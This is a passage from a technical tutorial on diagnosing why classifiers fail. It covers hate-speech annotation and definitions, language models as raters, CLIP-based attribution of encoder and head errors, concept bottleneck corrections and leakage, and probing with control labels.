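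Some definitions can be met by any one of several conditions. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) works through a definition of hate speech about sexual minorities, in which a text must either insult them or incite violence, hatred or discrimination. The necessary condition is therefore "insults or incites". Relabelling by "insults" alone would turn hate speech that incites without insulting into negative examples.

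A statutory definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Khurana and colleagues note that courts struggle to interpret hate speech consistently. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which deals with defamation under German criminal law, states that current systems only partly meet national legal thresholds.

### Asking for opinions or giving guidelines

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which records annotators' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which has annotators apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines.

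To compare the two, they split 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often two annotators in a group agreed, and Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

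| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |

The short definition worked no better than asking annotators for their opinions. Annotators may therefore apply different concepts even if they all accept the same brief list of conditions.

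This disagreement limits how well any network can score. If a share p of annotators choose the more popular answer for a post, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73.9% corresponds to a p of about 85%. If each label in a dataset came from one randomly chosen annotator, even a network that always gave the more popular answer would match at most about 85% of the labels, and fewer if some posts divide people more than others. With the detailed guidelines, the limit would be about 97%. The missing 15% would come from disagreement among annotators, so a researcher would find no faulty condition behind it.

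Relabelling fits prescriptive data much better, because its first step is to write down conditions that reproduce the original labels, and no list of conditions can reproduce labels that express many different opinions.

### Ten questions about each comment

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) asked annotators ten questions about each comment instead of using a single yes-or-no label. The questions covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, claims of inferior status, dehumanisation, calls for violence, calls for genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends a group, and whether it is hate speech overall. The last question had three possible answers and the others had five.

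11,143 crowd workers in the United States labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, so that workers who had otherwise seen different comments could be compared. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments remained after quality checks.

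A statistical model combines the answers into one score per comment. If pₖ is the probability that an annotator chooses answer k, where higher answers are more hateful, then

log(pₖ/pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how hateful a comment must be before annotators tend to answer "yes" to the question, α is the annotator's personal threshold, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving up to answer k. On a yes-or-no question, if one annotator has a 50% chance of answering "yes", another whose threshold is one unit higher has a 27% chance. The model attributes much of the disagreement to differences in strictness rather than to error.

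It also treats hate speech as a matter of degree, on a scale from supportive speech through hostility and dehumanisation to violence and genocide. A comment can be hostile enough to count as hate speech without calling for violence, so "calls for violence" is not a weaker property of hate speech. "Is disrespectful" is a better candidate.

The scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Kennedy and colleagues then trained networks to predict them. A network that predicted the score directly had an average error of 0.861 and a correlation of 0.839 with the real scores. One that first predicted the ten answers and combined them did slightly better, with an error of 0.849 and a correlation of 0.843. Predicting the component labels therefore added little accuracy, though it shows how the network arrived at its score.

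The components are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. The answers on violence and genocide had a correlation of 0.93, so a network that had learned to recognise only calls for violence could appear to recognise calls for genocide.

People also do not necessarily agree more about the components of hate speech than about the whole. In the full corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues found more agreement on the overall hate speech question than on any component. But on the 70 reference comments, which the researchers chose as clear examples of each level, the overall question ranked sixth out of ten for agreement. Agreement on these comments ranged from 0.81 for respect to 0.54 for status, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging some of the answer options raised agreement on most questions, so part of the disagreement was about degree.

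### Language models with components and changed definitions

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated comments as more hateful overall than the median human annotator did. Given their general strictness, all nine were more likely than expected to apply the overall label "hate speech", but they were generally less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanising a group or calling for violence or genocide.

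One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people found it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models found it violent, but 75% of people also found it genocidal and only one model did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally and tend to call any negative language near a mention of a group hate speech.

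The models agreed with one another on the overall label more than people did (0.86 compared with 0.66 on the reference comments), but they matched the median human answer less well on this question than on any of the other nine. Language models may therefore label consistently while applying a different concept from the one people use.

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) changed the definition of hate speech by splitting 20 definitions into 14 elements and recombining these into prompts. Their basic definition is content that conveys malevolent intentions towards a group or individual because of characteristics attributed to the group. Without the requirement about group characteristics, it describes offensive language, which they treat as a broader category that includes all hate speech.

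The tests used three small language models, all much weaker than current ones, and 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. The definition given to the model changed while the labels stayed the same, which is the reverse of relabelling. A model that followed the offensive-language definition perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on every text that was offensive but not hateful.

Restoring the missing condition changed macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts, by −1.5 to +2.4 percentage points. The score rose for Llama 3 on all three datasets and fell for Mistral on all three. The models may have made little use of the condition, or the datasets may have contained too few texts that failed only that condition to change the score much.

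Telling Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions don't count as hate speech reduced its error rate on misleading but non-hateful texts from 34.8% to 23.3%. Llama 3 misclassified 93.75% of a group of texts that oppose hate speech, such as sentences that quote a hateful statement to condemn it. These texts mention a targeted group and contain hostile words but lack hostile intent, so they work as single-failure examples for intent.

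*DefVerify* (2024) tested trained models instead of prompted ones, with six widely used datasets. For most of the datasets, the models failed to recognise aspects of hate speech that the dataset's own definition mentions.

### Image categories that change as people think

A single person's definition can also change during labelling. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) built a system that helps people work out what they mean by a visual concept such as "healthy food". The system's final output is a written definition, which a vision-language model uses to classify images.

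The system first tries to split the concept into simpler parts. The general design allows up to three parts joined by "and" or "or", but the working version prompts for at most two necessary conditions that together are equivalent to the concept. The user then chooses which kinds of image each part should include or exclude.

Next, the system finds borderline images, such as healthy dishes with creamy sauce. The user labels them and can explain each decision. A language model proposes revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best fits all the user's labels so far, including those from earlier rounds, when the user may have understood the concept differently. For a relabelling run, it would be safer to recheck the early labels once the definition has settled.

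Nine people without professional moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions. They used the system for one concept. For the other, they wrote a definition by hand, with the help of an image search engine and optional machine-written suggestions. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Afterwards they labelled 200 new images according to their own understanding of the concepts. The table gives average F1 scores against those labels.

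| Concept and method | Initial description | Automatic expansion | Participant's final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Scores for the two concepts rose by 0.11 and 0.10 over the initial description when participants used the system. When they worked by hand, the score rose by 0.08 for one concept and fell by 0.03 for the other. Participants also reported less effort and stress with the system, and all preferred it.

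The two groups for "healthy food" had very different starting scores, 0.48 and 0.82, on the same test images. The initial classifier's precision and recall suggest that the groups judged the images differently. If the classifier accepted about the same images in both groups, the people who worked by hand counted more than twice as many images as healthy food. The two groups were effectively testing different target concepts with different base rates, so Wang and colleagues compare improvements rather than final scores.

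The study is small. It tested the system only as a whole, so it doesn't show whether splitting the concept into conditions helped. The advantage over writing by hand also depended on the classifier. When the researchers gave the finished definitions for "paid to play" to two other models, the handwritten ones produced larger gains (0.15 and 0.12, compared with 0.06 and 0.10).

Some concepts may not be divisible into parts. Wang and colleagues also examined 20 definitions by professional content moderators. The moderators divided "before-and-after transformations for achievements" into a layout and an achievement, but treated "beautiful images" as a single unit.

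### When a supposed condition is not necessary

The argument from weaker properties requires every positive example of the target concept to have the weaker property. Suppose a researcher assumes that all hate speech is insulting and has 1,000 comments like these (the numbers are invented).

| Kind of comment | Number | Hate speech, according to annotators | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults aimed at a group | 320 | yes | yes |
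| Polite calls to exclude a group | 80 | yes | no |
| Insults unrelated to any group | 200 | no | yes |
| Everything else | 400 | no | no |

To save work, the researcher might label all 400 hate speech comments as insulting and check only the rest. This mislabels the 80 hate speech comments that are not insulting. A network that recognises insults perfectly would accept 520 of the 600 comments labelled insulting and reject all 400 labelled not insulting, for a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. The researcher would wrongly attribute the 80 labelling errors to the network.

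Having annotators check every comment for insults corrects the insult labels but doesn't settle how to define hate speech. If the researcher then defines it as "insulting and aimed at a group", the 80 polite calls for exclusion become negatives. A network that matches the annotators' hate speech labels on every comment then appears to make 80 mistakes, all on comments that fail only the insult condition. This looks exactly like masking, but the mismatch comes from the researcher's definition.

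Annotators can catch the problem before any training by checking whether each target positive has the property. In the example, 80 of 400 positives (20%) lack it, so insult is not a necessary condition. If 300 randomly chosen positives all have the property, the share of all positives that lack it is probably below 1%.

A few exceptions don't settle the matter, because annotators make mistakes. Under the model behind the Measuring Hate Speech scores, a comment three units above the threshold for a yes-or-no question still gets a "no" about 5% of the time. Someone should reread the exceptions and decide whether the annotator misjudged the property or the target label, or whether the example is a real counterexample.

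Ideally, the same person should judge both the property and the target concept, since two people's answers may differ only because they use different definitions. Language models are a risky substitute for human annotators because they apply "hate speech" broadly and "dehumanising" strictly, so they would probably find more hate speech that isn't dehumanising than people would.

Even when all annotators use the same definition, their majority votes can violate it. Suppose three annotators all define hate speech as hostile language aimed at a group.

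| Annotator | Hostile? | Aimed at a group? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority labels are inconsistent even though each annotator is consistent. The check for necessity would miss this, because everyone who votes for "hate speech" also votes for both conditions. A researcher should also compare the conjunction of the conditions with the target label, and look at individual annotators' answers if the two differ.

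### Family resemblance and prototypes

A more basic objection is that many concepts have no necessary conditions. In the Philosophical Investigations (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as an example. Some games have winners, some require skill and some are played alone, but it is hard to name an informative feature that all of them share. Wittgenstein compared their overlapping similarities to the resemblances among family members.

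In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. On this view, people may judge whether something belongs to a category by its similarity to typical members, or prototypes, rather than by checking a list of conditions.

To see the effect on relabelling, suppose that a concept has five possible features and applies to anything with at least three of them. Of the 32 combinations of features, 16 qualify. Each feature is missing from 5 of those 16, so the check would find that 31% of positives lack it. None of the five features is a component condition.

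Weaker properties still exist, however. Anything with at least three of the five features must have at least one of any chosen three, so "has the first, second or third feature" is true of every positive. A researcher could relabel by that property, but it excludes only four of the 32 possible combinations of features, so testing whether a network can learn it would reveal little about why the network fails on the whole concept. Relabelling therefore remains possible despite the objection, but the only properties left to test can be uninformative.

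One reply is that diagnosis needs only a working definition. A moderation team can decide that hate speech must target one of a fixed list of groups, whether or not the ordinary concept requires this. The team should then include the definition when it reports the result, as in "under these guidelines, networks of this kind don't learn to recognise the target group". Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports this reply, since people with different opinions applied the same detailed guidelines quite consistently.

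The reply works only if the original labels follow the same definition. If they came from people's opinions, the failed network was trained to predict those opinions, and a new definition can't explain its errors without further evidence. The team would have to relabel the original examples under its guidelines and train a new network on them before testing any weaker property. If the opinions themselves matter, the team could instead run the procedure separately for each annotator, or for groups of annotators who use the concept similarly, if each has labelled enough examples.

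## Checking the properties inside the model that failed

An agreed definition makes clear what the labels mean, but training a new network on the relabelled task shows only what that network can learn. The failed network may have learned less. For example, the welfare-benefit networks missed a distance condition that their architecture could learn.

Researchers can test the failed network on examples that isolate one condition, and they can also examine its internals. They can compare its features with another model's, edit its property scores if it was designed to compute them, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations (the values its units compute for a given input).

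### Encoder errors and head errors

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns pixels into a list of numbers called features, and the head turns the features into a class. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which part caused each of a ResNet18's mistakes. The network sorted images into ten classes, such as truck, ship and frog, and misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images.

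For comparison, they used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions so that an image and a fitting description get similar features. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the class whose caption, such as "an image of a truck", is most similar to it. CLIP classified 98.79% of the test images correctly.

The two models' features are not directly comparable, so the researchers fitted a map that converts ResNet18's features z into CLIP's:

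r(z) = Mz + d.

They chose M and d to make the converted features as close as possible to CLIP's own features for the same images. For each image that CLIP classified correctly but ResNet18 misclassified, they then compared the converted features with the class captions.

- If the captions give the wrong class, the features probably describe the image badly. This is an encoder error.
- If the captions give the right class, the features were probably good enough and ResNet18's head misread them. This is a head error.

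When both parts are faulty, the rule attributes the failure to the encoder, because repairing the encoder would require a new head anyway. CLIP also misclassified 18 of the 163 images, so the rule doesn't apply to those. Of the other 145 failures, the rule attributed 61 to the encoder and 84 to the head.

### Twenty-two misclassified trucks

The test set contains 502 trucks, and ResNet18 misclassified 28 of them. CLIP classified 22 of the 28 correctly. The rule assigned 8 of those 22 errors to the encoder and 14 to the head.

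To find out which properties were involved, Hu and colleagues tested statements such as "wheels > ears", which is true of an image if its converted features are closer to captions about wheels than to captions about ears. The method needs a list of the properties that matter for each class, but no property labels for individual images. For trucks, 6 of the 18 properties matter (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall). Pairing each of these with each of the other 12 gives 72 statements that should be true.

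The researchers compared how often each of the 72 statements held for misclassified and correctly classified trucks. For the encoder errors, the rates differed by 0.25 to 0.45 on ten statements, eight of which involved wheels or text. For the head errors, the rates differed by more than 0.2 on only two statements. Hu and colleagues infer that the model has particular trouble with images that contain wheels or text.

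The groups are too small to support much of this. With eight trucks, a difference of 0.25 to 0.45 amounts to two to four images. The average difference over all 324 statements was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors, which fits the idea that encoder errors distort more properties. But smaller groups vary more by chance, and that alone could make the average for 8 trucks up to about 1.3 times the average for 14, compared with the observed ratio of 1.5. Some statements about text also failed often for trucks that ResNet18 classified correctly, so weak recognition of text can't be enough on its own to cause an error.

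### What a head error shows

Choosing the caption most similar to the converted features is mathematically equivalent to applying a linear classifier to ResNet18's own features, and ResNet18's head is also a linear classifier. A head error therefore means that another linear head, one that wasn't fitted to this image, classifies the image correctly. That head might do worse on other images, so a head error doesn't prove that a better head exists overall.

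Some of the errors attributed to the encoder may instead come from the map, which accounts for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's features and loses the rest. Applying the same test to images that ResNet18 classifies correctly would show how often the map alone produces a wrong class.

Hu and colleagues checked the rule by deliberately damaging the network. The rule assigned 91% of the resulting errors to the encoder when they randomised a few units throughout it, and 98% to the head when they randomised part of the head. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, the rule wrongly assigned 72% of the errors to the head. Evidently, damaged features can still work well enough with CLIP's captions but no longer suit the original head.

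The method also works only on kinds of images that CLIP handles well. This version of CLIP was right on only 14.8% of images after changes in brightness, so the method would be of little use for diagnosing a classifier that fails in poor light.

### Models that predict properties first

A concept bottleneck model has the properties built in. It first predicts a set of named properties, which this literature calls concepts, and then predicts the class from them alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. If g predicts the properties from an input x and f predicts the class from the properties, the model's answer is

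ŷ = f(g(x)).

They tested bottleneck models on knee X-rays, with ten properties such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network. On the birds, they misclassified 20% to 24% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

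This design lets one test what caused an error by replacing a single predicted property with its true value and running f again. If the model gives the right class, the wrong property value was enough to cause the mistake. If the class is still wrong when every property is right, either f is at fault or the list of properties lacks something the class depends on. On the X-rays, correcting two properties reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

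How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped most in models whose two stages were trained separately, with f learning from the true property values. They trained the stages of other models together, using a setting that balanced property accuracy against class accuracy. When this setting strongly favoured class accuracy, inserting the true property values slightly increased the error.

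Another weakness of the bird attributes is that they are assigned by species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. A network may then get the wing colour right by recognising the species, instead of using the colour to identify the species, especially since attributes can be harder to learn than classes.

### When true values make the answer worse

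In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on a much larger scale. Their model scores images and class names on the same properties and picks the class that best matches the image. The researchers edited the image scores using yes-or-no property labels from an object detector.

| Edit to the property scores | ImageNet accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Bird accuracy |
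|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | | | 76.5% |
| Replace all scores with the yes-or-no labels | 49.4% | 45.7% | 49.8% | 58.6% |
| Set every score not labelled "yes" to zero | 50.7% | 27.0% | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| Small increase for properties labelled "yes" | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% | 83.2% |
| Twice that increase | 84.7% | 51.1% | 7.8% | 77.2% |
| Four times that increase | 77.3% | 52.8% | 17.3% | 71.7% |

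On ImageNet, replacing the learned scores with labels corrected nearly half of the model's errors but made about half of its correct answers wrong. Accuracy fell because the model had far more correct answers than errors to begin with. Shi and colleagues point out that the detector misses properties, that the labels discard how strongly each property is present, and that the resulting scores are unlike anything in the model's training. They conclude that the poor result doesn't prove the learned scores are meaningless.

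The small increase worked much better. As a control, the researchers assigned the increases to the wrong properties, which gave 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the birds. The benefit therefore depended on which properties they increased.

But it may not come entirely from the properties themselves. For training images, the detector looked only for properties that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If the test labels came from the same procedure, increasing those scores also gave the model information about the right class. The control, which assigns the increases to the wrong properties, removes this information along with the properties' meaning, so it can't separate their effects.

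Changing a single score can still help explain an error. The model labelled one image "barbershop" largely because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop", although the image contained no such sign. Setting that score to zero corrected the answer.

Corrections can also do harm when properties depend on one another. In *TRACE*, Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck model that compares two brain scans and classifies how a tumour has responded to treatment. It estimates the tumour's size in each scan, calculates the percentage change with a fixed formula, and predicts one of four outcomes. Volume growth of 40% or more counts as progression.

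Suppose the true volumes are 10 and 12 cm³, and the model estimates 5 and 6. Both estimates are wrong, but the calculated growth of 20% is right. Correcting only the second estimate raises the calculated growth to 140% (from 5 to 12), which falsely suggests progression.

This may be why the order of corrections mattered. The model's average F1 score over the four outcomes was 0.477 without corrections. With one to eight corrections, starting with the most helpful, it averaged 0.576. With randomly chosen corrections, it averaged 0.392 and fell below the uncorrected score once more than two were made. The researchers identified the most helpful corrections by measuring their effect on the same part of the data, so 0.576 is probably optimistic.

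In the same study, a written rule didn't reproduce the experts' labels. Applying the published size thresholds to the true measurements matched the experts in only 60% of cases and found none of the 26 complete responses. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts also considered factors such as steroid use and clinical deterioration. A model that measured every tumour perfectly would still need to learn the rest of the experts' judgment.

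### Leakage

Corrections can mislead for another reason, called leakage. A property score may carry information about the class that the property itself doesn't contain.

For example, suppose crows and ravens are equally common and both have black wings. A model might give "black wings" a score of 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for ravens. Both scores mean "yes", but f can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Raising a raven's score from 0.8 to 1 to correct it may then change the answer to "crow", even though the model was already right about the wings.

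*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the class y when one already knows the yes-or-no properties c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H measures the remaining uncertainty. In the example, wing colour leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species and the exact scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

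Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it with the properties that are least related to the class. The true values of these properties should predict the class badly, so if the model's scores for them predict it better, the scores are leaking information about the class.

A model can even classify accurately when its properties are meaningless. Shi and colleagues describe earlier findings that a bottleneck model with enough property scores can classify well when the weights that produce those scores are random. The scores then mix the encoder's features without losing them, and a linear f can undo the mixing.

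Measurements on trained models also find leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more information the predicted properties carry about the class than the true ones do. The result was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each property by a list of numbers instead of one score. A third design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image without using its property scores. Low leakage is therefore reassuring only if the class prediction depends on the properties.

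*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) used small classifiers to examine concept embedding models on the same bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Classifiers given the models' internal lists identified the species more accurately than classifiers given only the property scores, by 5.3 percentage points in one setting and 16.3 in a harder one. Anyone who inspected only the scores would miss this extra information about the species.

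Rounding every score to yes or no removes the fine differences, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage occurs even with yes-or-no values. For instance, a model could output "yes" for an irrelevant property whenever the input is a crow.

### Grouping errors by their wrong properties

Correcting one image at a time is slow, and a single mistake may be a fluke. CB-SLICE, a method by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), looks for patterns among all the errors of a bottleneck model. It finds the properties whose values most affect the class prediction, clusters the misclassified examples by their scores on those properties, and lists the properties that best characterise each cluster.

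One cluster contained land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds. They stood in front of water, but the background doesn't fully explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. These birds also had a wrong score for "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so the background and the wrong size score together explain the errors better.

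Tests on a model that adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 found two kinds of fault. In one cluster, the model misread the right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised two ones correctly but still gave the wrong sum. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, and this cluster contained the uncoloured ones. The model could read the digits, but it had seen too few uncoloured pairs to learn how to combine them. In a relabelling experiment, a model with this second fault would succeed on every property but fail on the full task.

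CB-SLICE also recovered error groups that the researchers had set up in advance. On the digit puzzle, with both stages trained together, the ten most typical examples in the matching clusters all belonged to the intended groups. With the best competing method, about half did.

But checking the properties inside the model requires complete and accurate property labels, and it only works on a bottleneck model. If the original classifier was an ordinary network, someone must first train a bottleneck version of it. The diagnosis then concerns the new network, not the original, as it does with relabelling.

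### Probes and control labels

Probes also work with ordinary networks, since training one needs only the failed network's activations for a set of labelled inputs. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes a probe's accuracy as a proxy for how well the network encodes the property.

A probe may also learn to compute the property itself. An image's pixels contain all the information a classifier could need, so a large enough probe could succeed even on the raw input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect with control labels. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control, they gave every distinct word one random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real ones. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising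 each word and memorising its tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large probe could have got most of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column "selectivity" and prefer probes with high selectivity.

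Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise rather than from encoding parts of speech better.

Later papers dispute how to read the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word's random tag never changes with context, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control is an unnaturally simple task that is best solved by pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method scored 74.48% on control labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper showed the opposite. High control accuracy counts against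 a probe only if the activations don't help with the random labels, and activations that clearly identify each word do help.

A control is most useful when it preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an internal state from a language model's written-out reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. Probes with the real labels still did better than those with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

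For "has wheels", the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels separately among vehicles and among everything else. A probe that detects only whether something is a vehicle would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels.

### Present but not used

Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain a property. The network may ignore it.

Suppose the head calculates a score w · z from the features z, and a probe reads a property from them along a direction v. Moving the features a distance t in that direction changes the head's score by

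t(w · v).

If w · v is zero, the probe can predict the property perfectly even though the head does not use it. For example, a bracket classifier could encode whether a string breaks the prefix condition but still classify the string only by comparing the counts.

Testing whether the network uses the property requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. This is harder than in a bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues point out that even when a combination of units predicts a property well, it is unclear how to alter that property alone. Moving the features along v might change an object's apparent size or colour as well as the property, and any of these changes could cause the new answer.

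A failed probe is inconclusive too. The property may be in another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, linear probes on an ordinary network got 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for a bottleneck model's scores. Yet the ordinary network was better at identifying the species. It may have stored the attributes in a less accessible form, or used other features.

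### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What gets trained | Labels needed | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling run | A new copy of the whole network | The weaker property for every input | This kind of network can learn the property, or a shortcut to it | It didn't learn the property with these data and settings |
| Comparison with CLIP | A linear map between the two models' features | The class of each image, and a list of relevant properties for each class | Right class from the converted features: another linear head can classify this image | Wrong class: the encoder or the map lost something |
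| Correction in a bottleneck model | Nothing, if the failed model has a bottleneck; otherwise a new model | Classes and properties for training, and true property values for the inputs to be corrected | The answer becomes right: the new value was enough to fix it, perhaps with help from leakage | The answer stays wrong: the cause may be another property, the class predictor or an incomplete list |
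| Probe | A small classifier on the frozen network | The property for a sample of inputs, and control labels | The activations contain the property, or something that accompanies it | This probe couldn't read the property from this layer |

A relabelling run and a probe are most informative together. For example, a bracket network might accept strings that fail only the prefix condition. If a fresh copy learns the prefix condition but a probe can't detect it in the original, the original network probably never learned it, and the natural fix is to add more single-failure examples to the training data. If the probe correctly flags the strings that the network wrongly accepts, the network already contains the information, and retraining the head may be enough. If the fresh copy and the probe both fail, it makes sense to try a different encoding of the strings or a deeper network before collecting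 more data.
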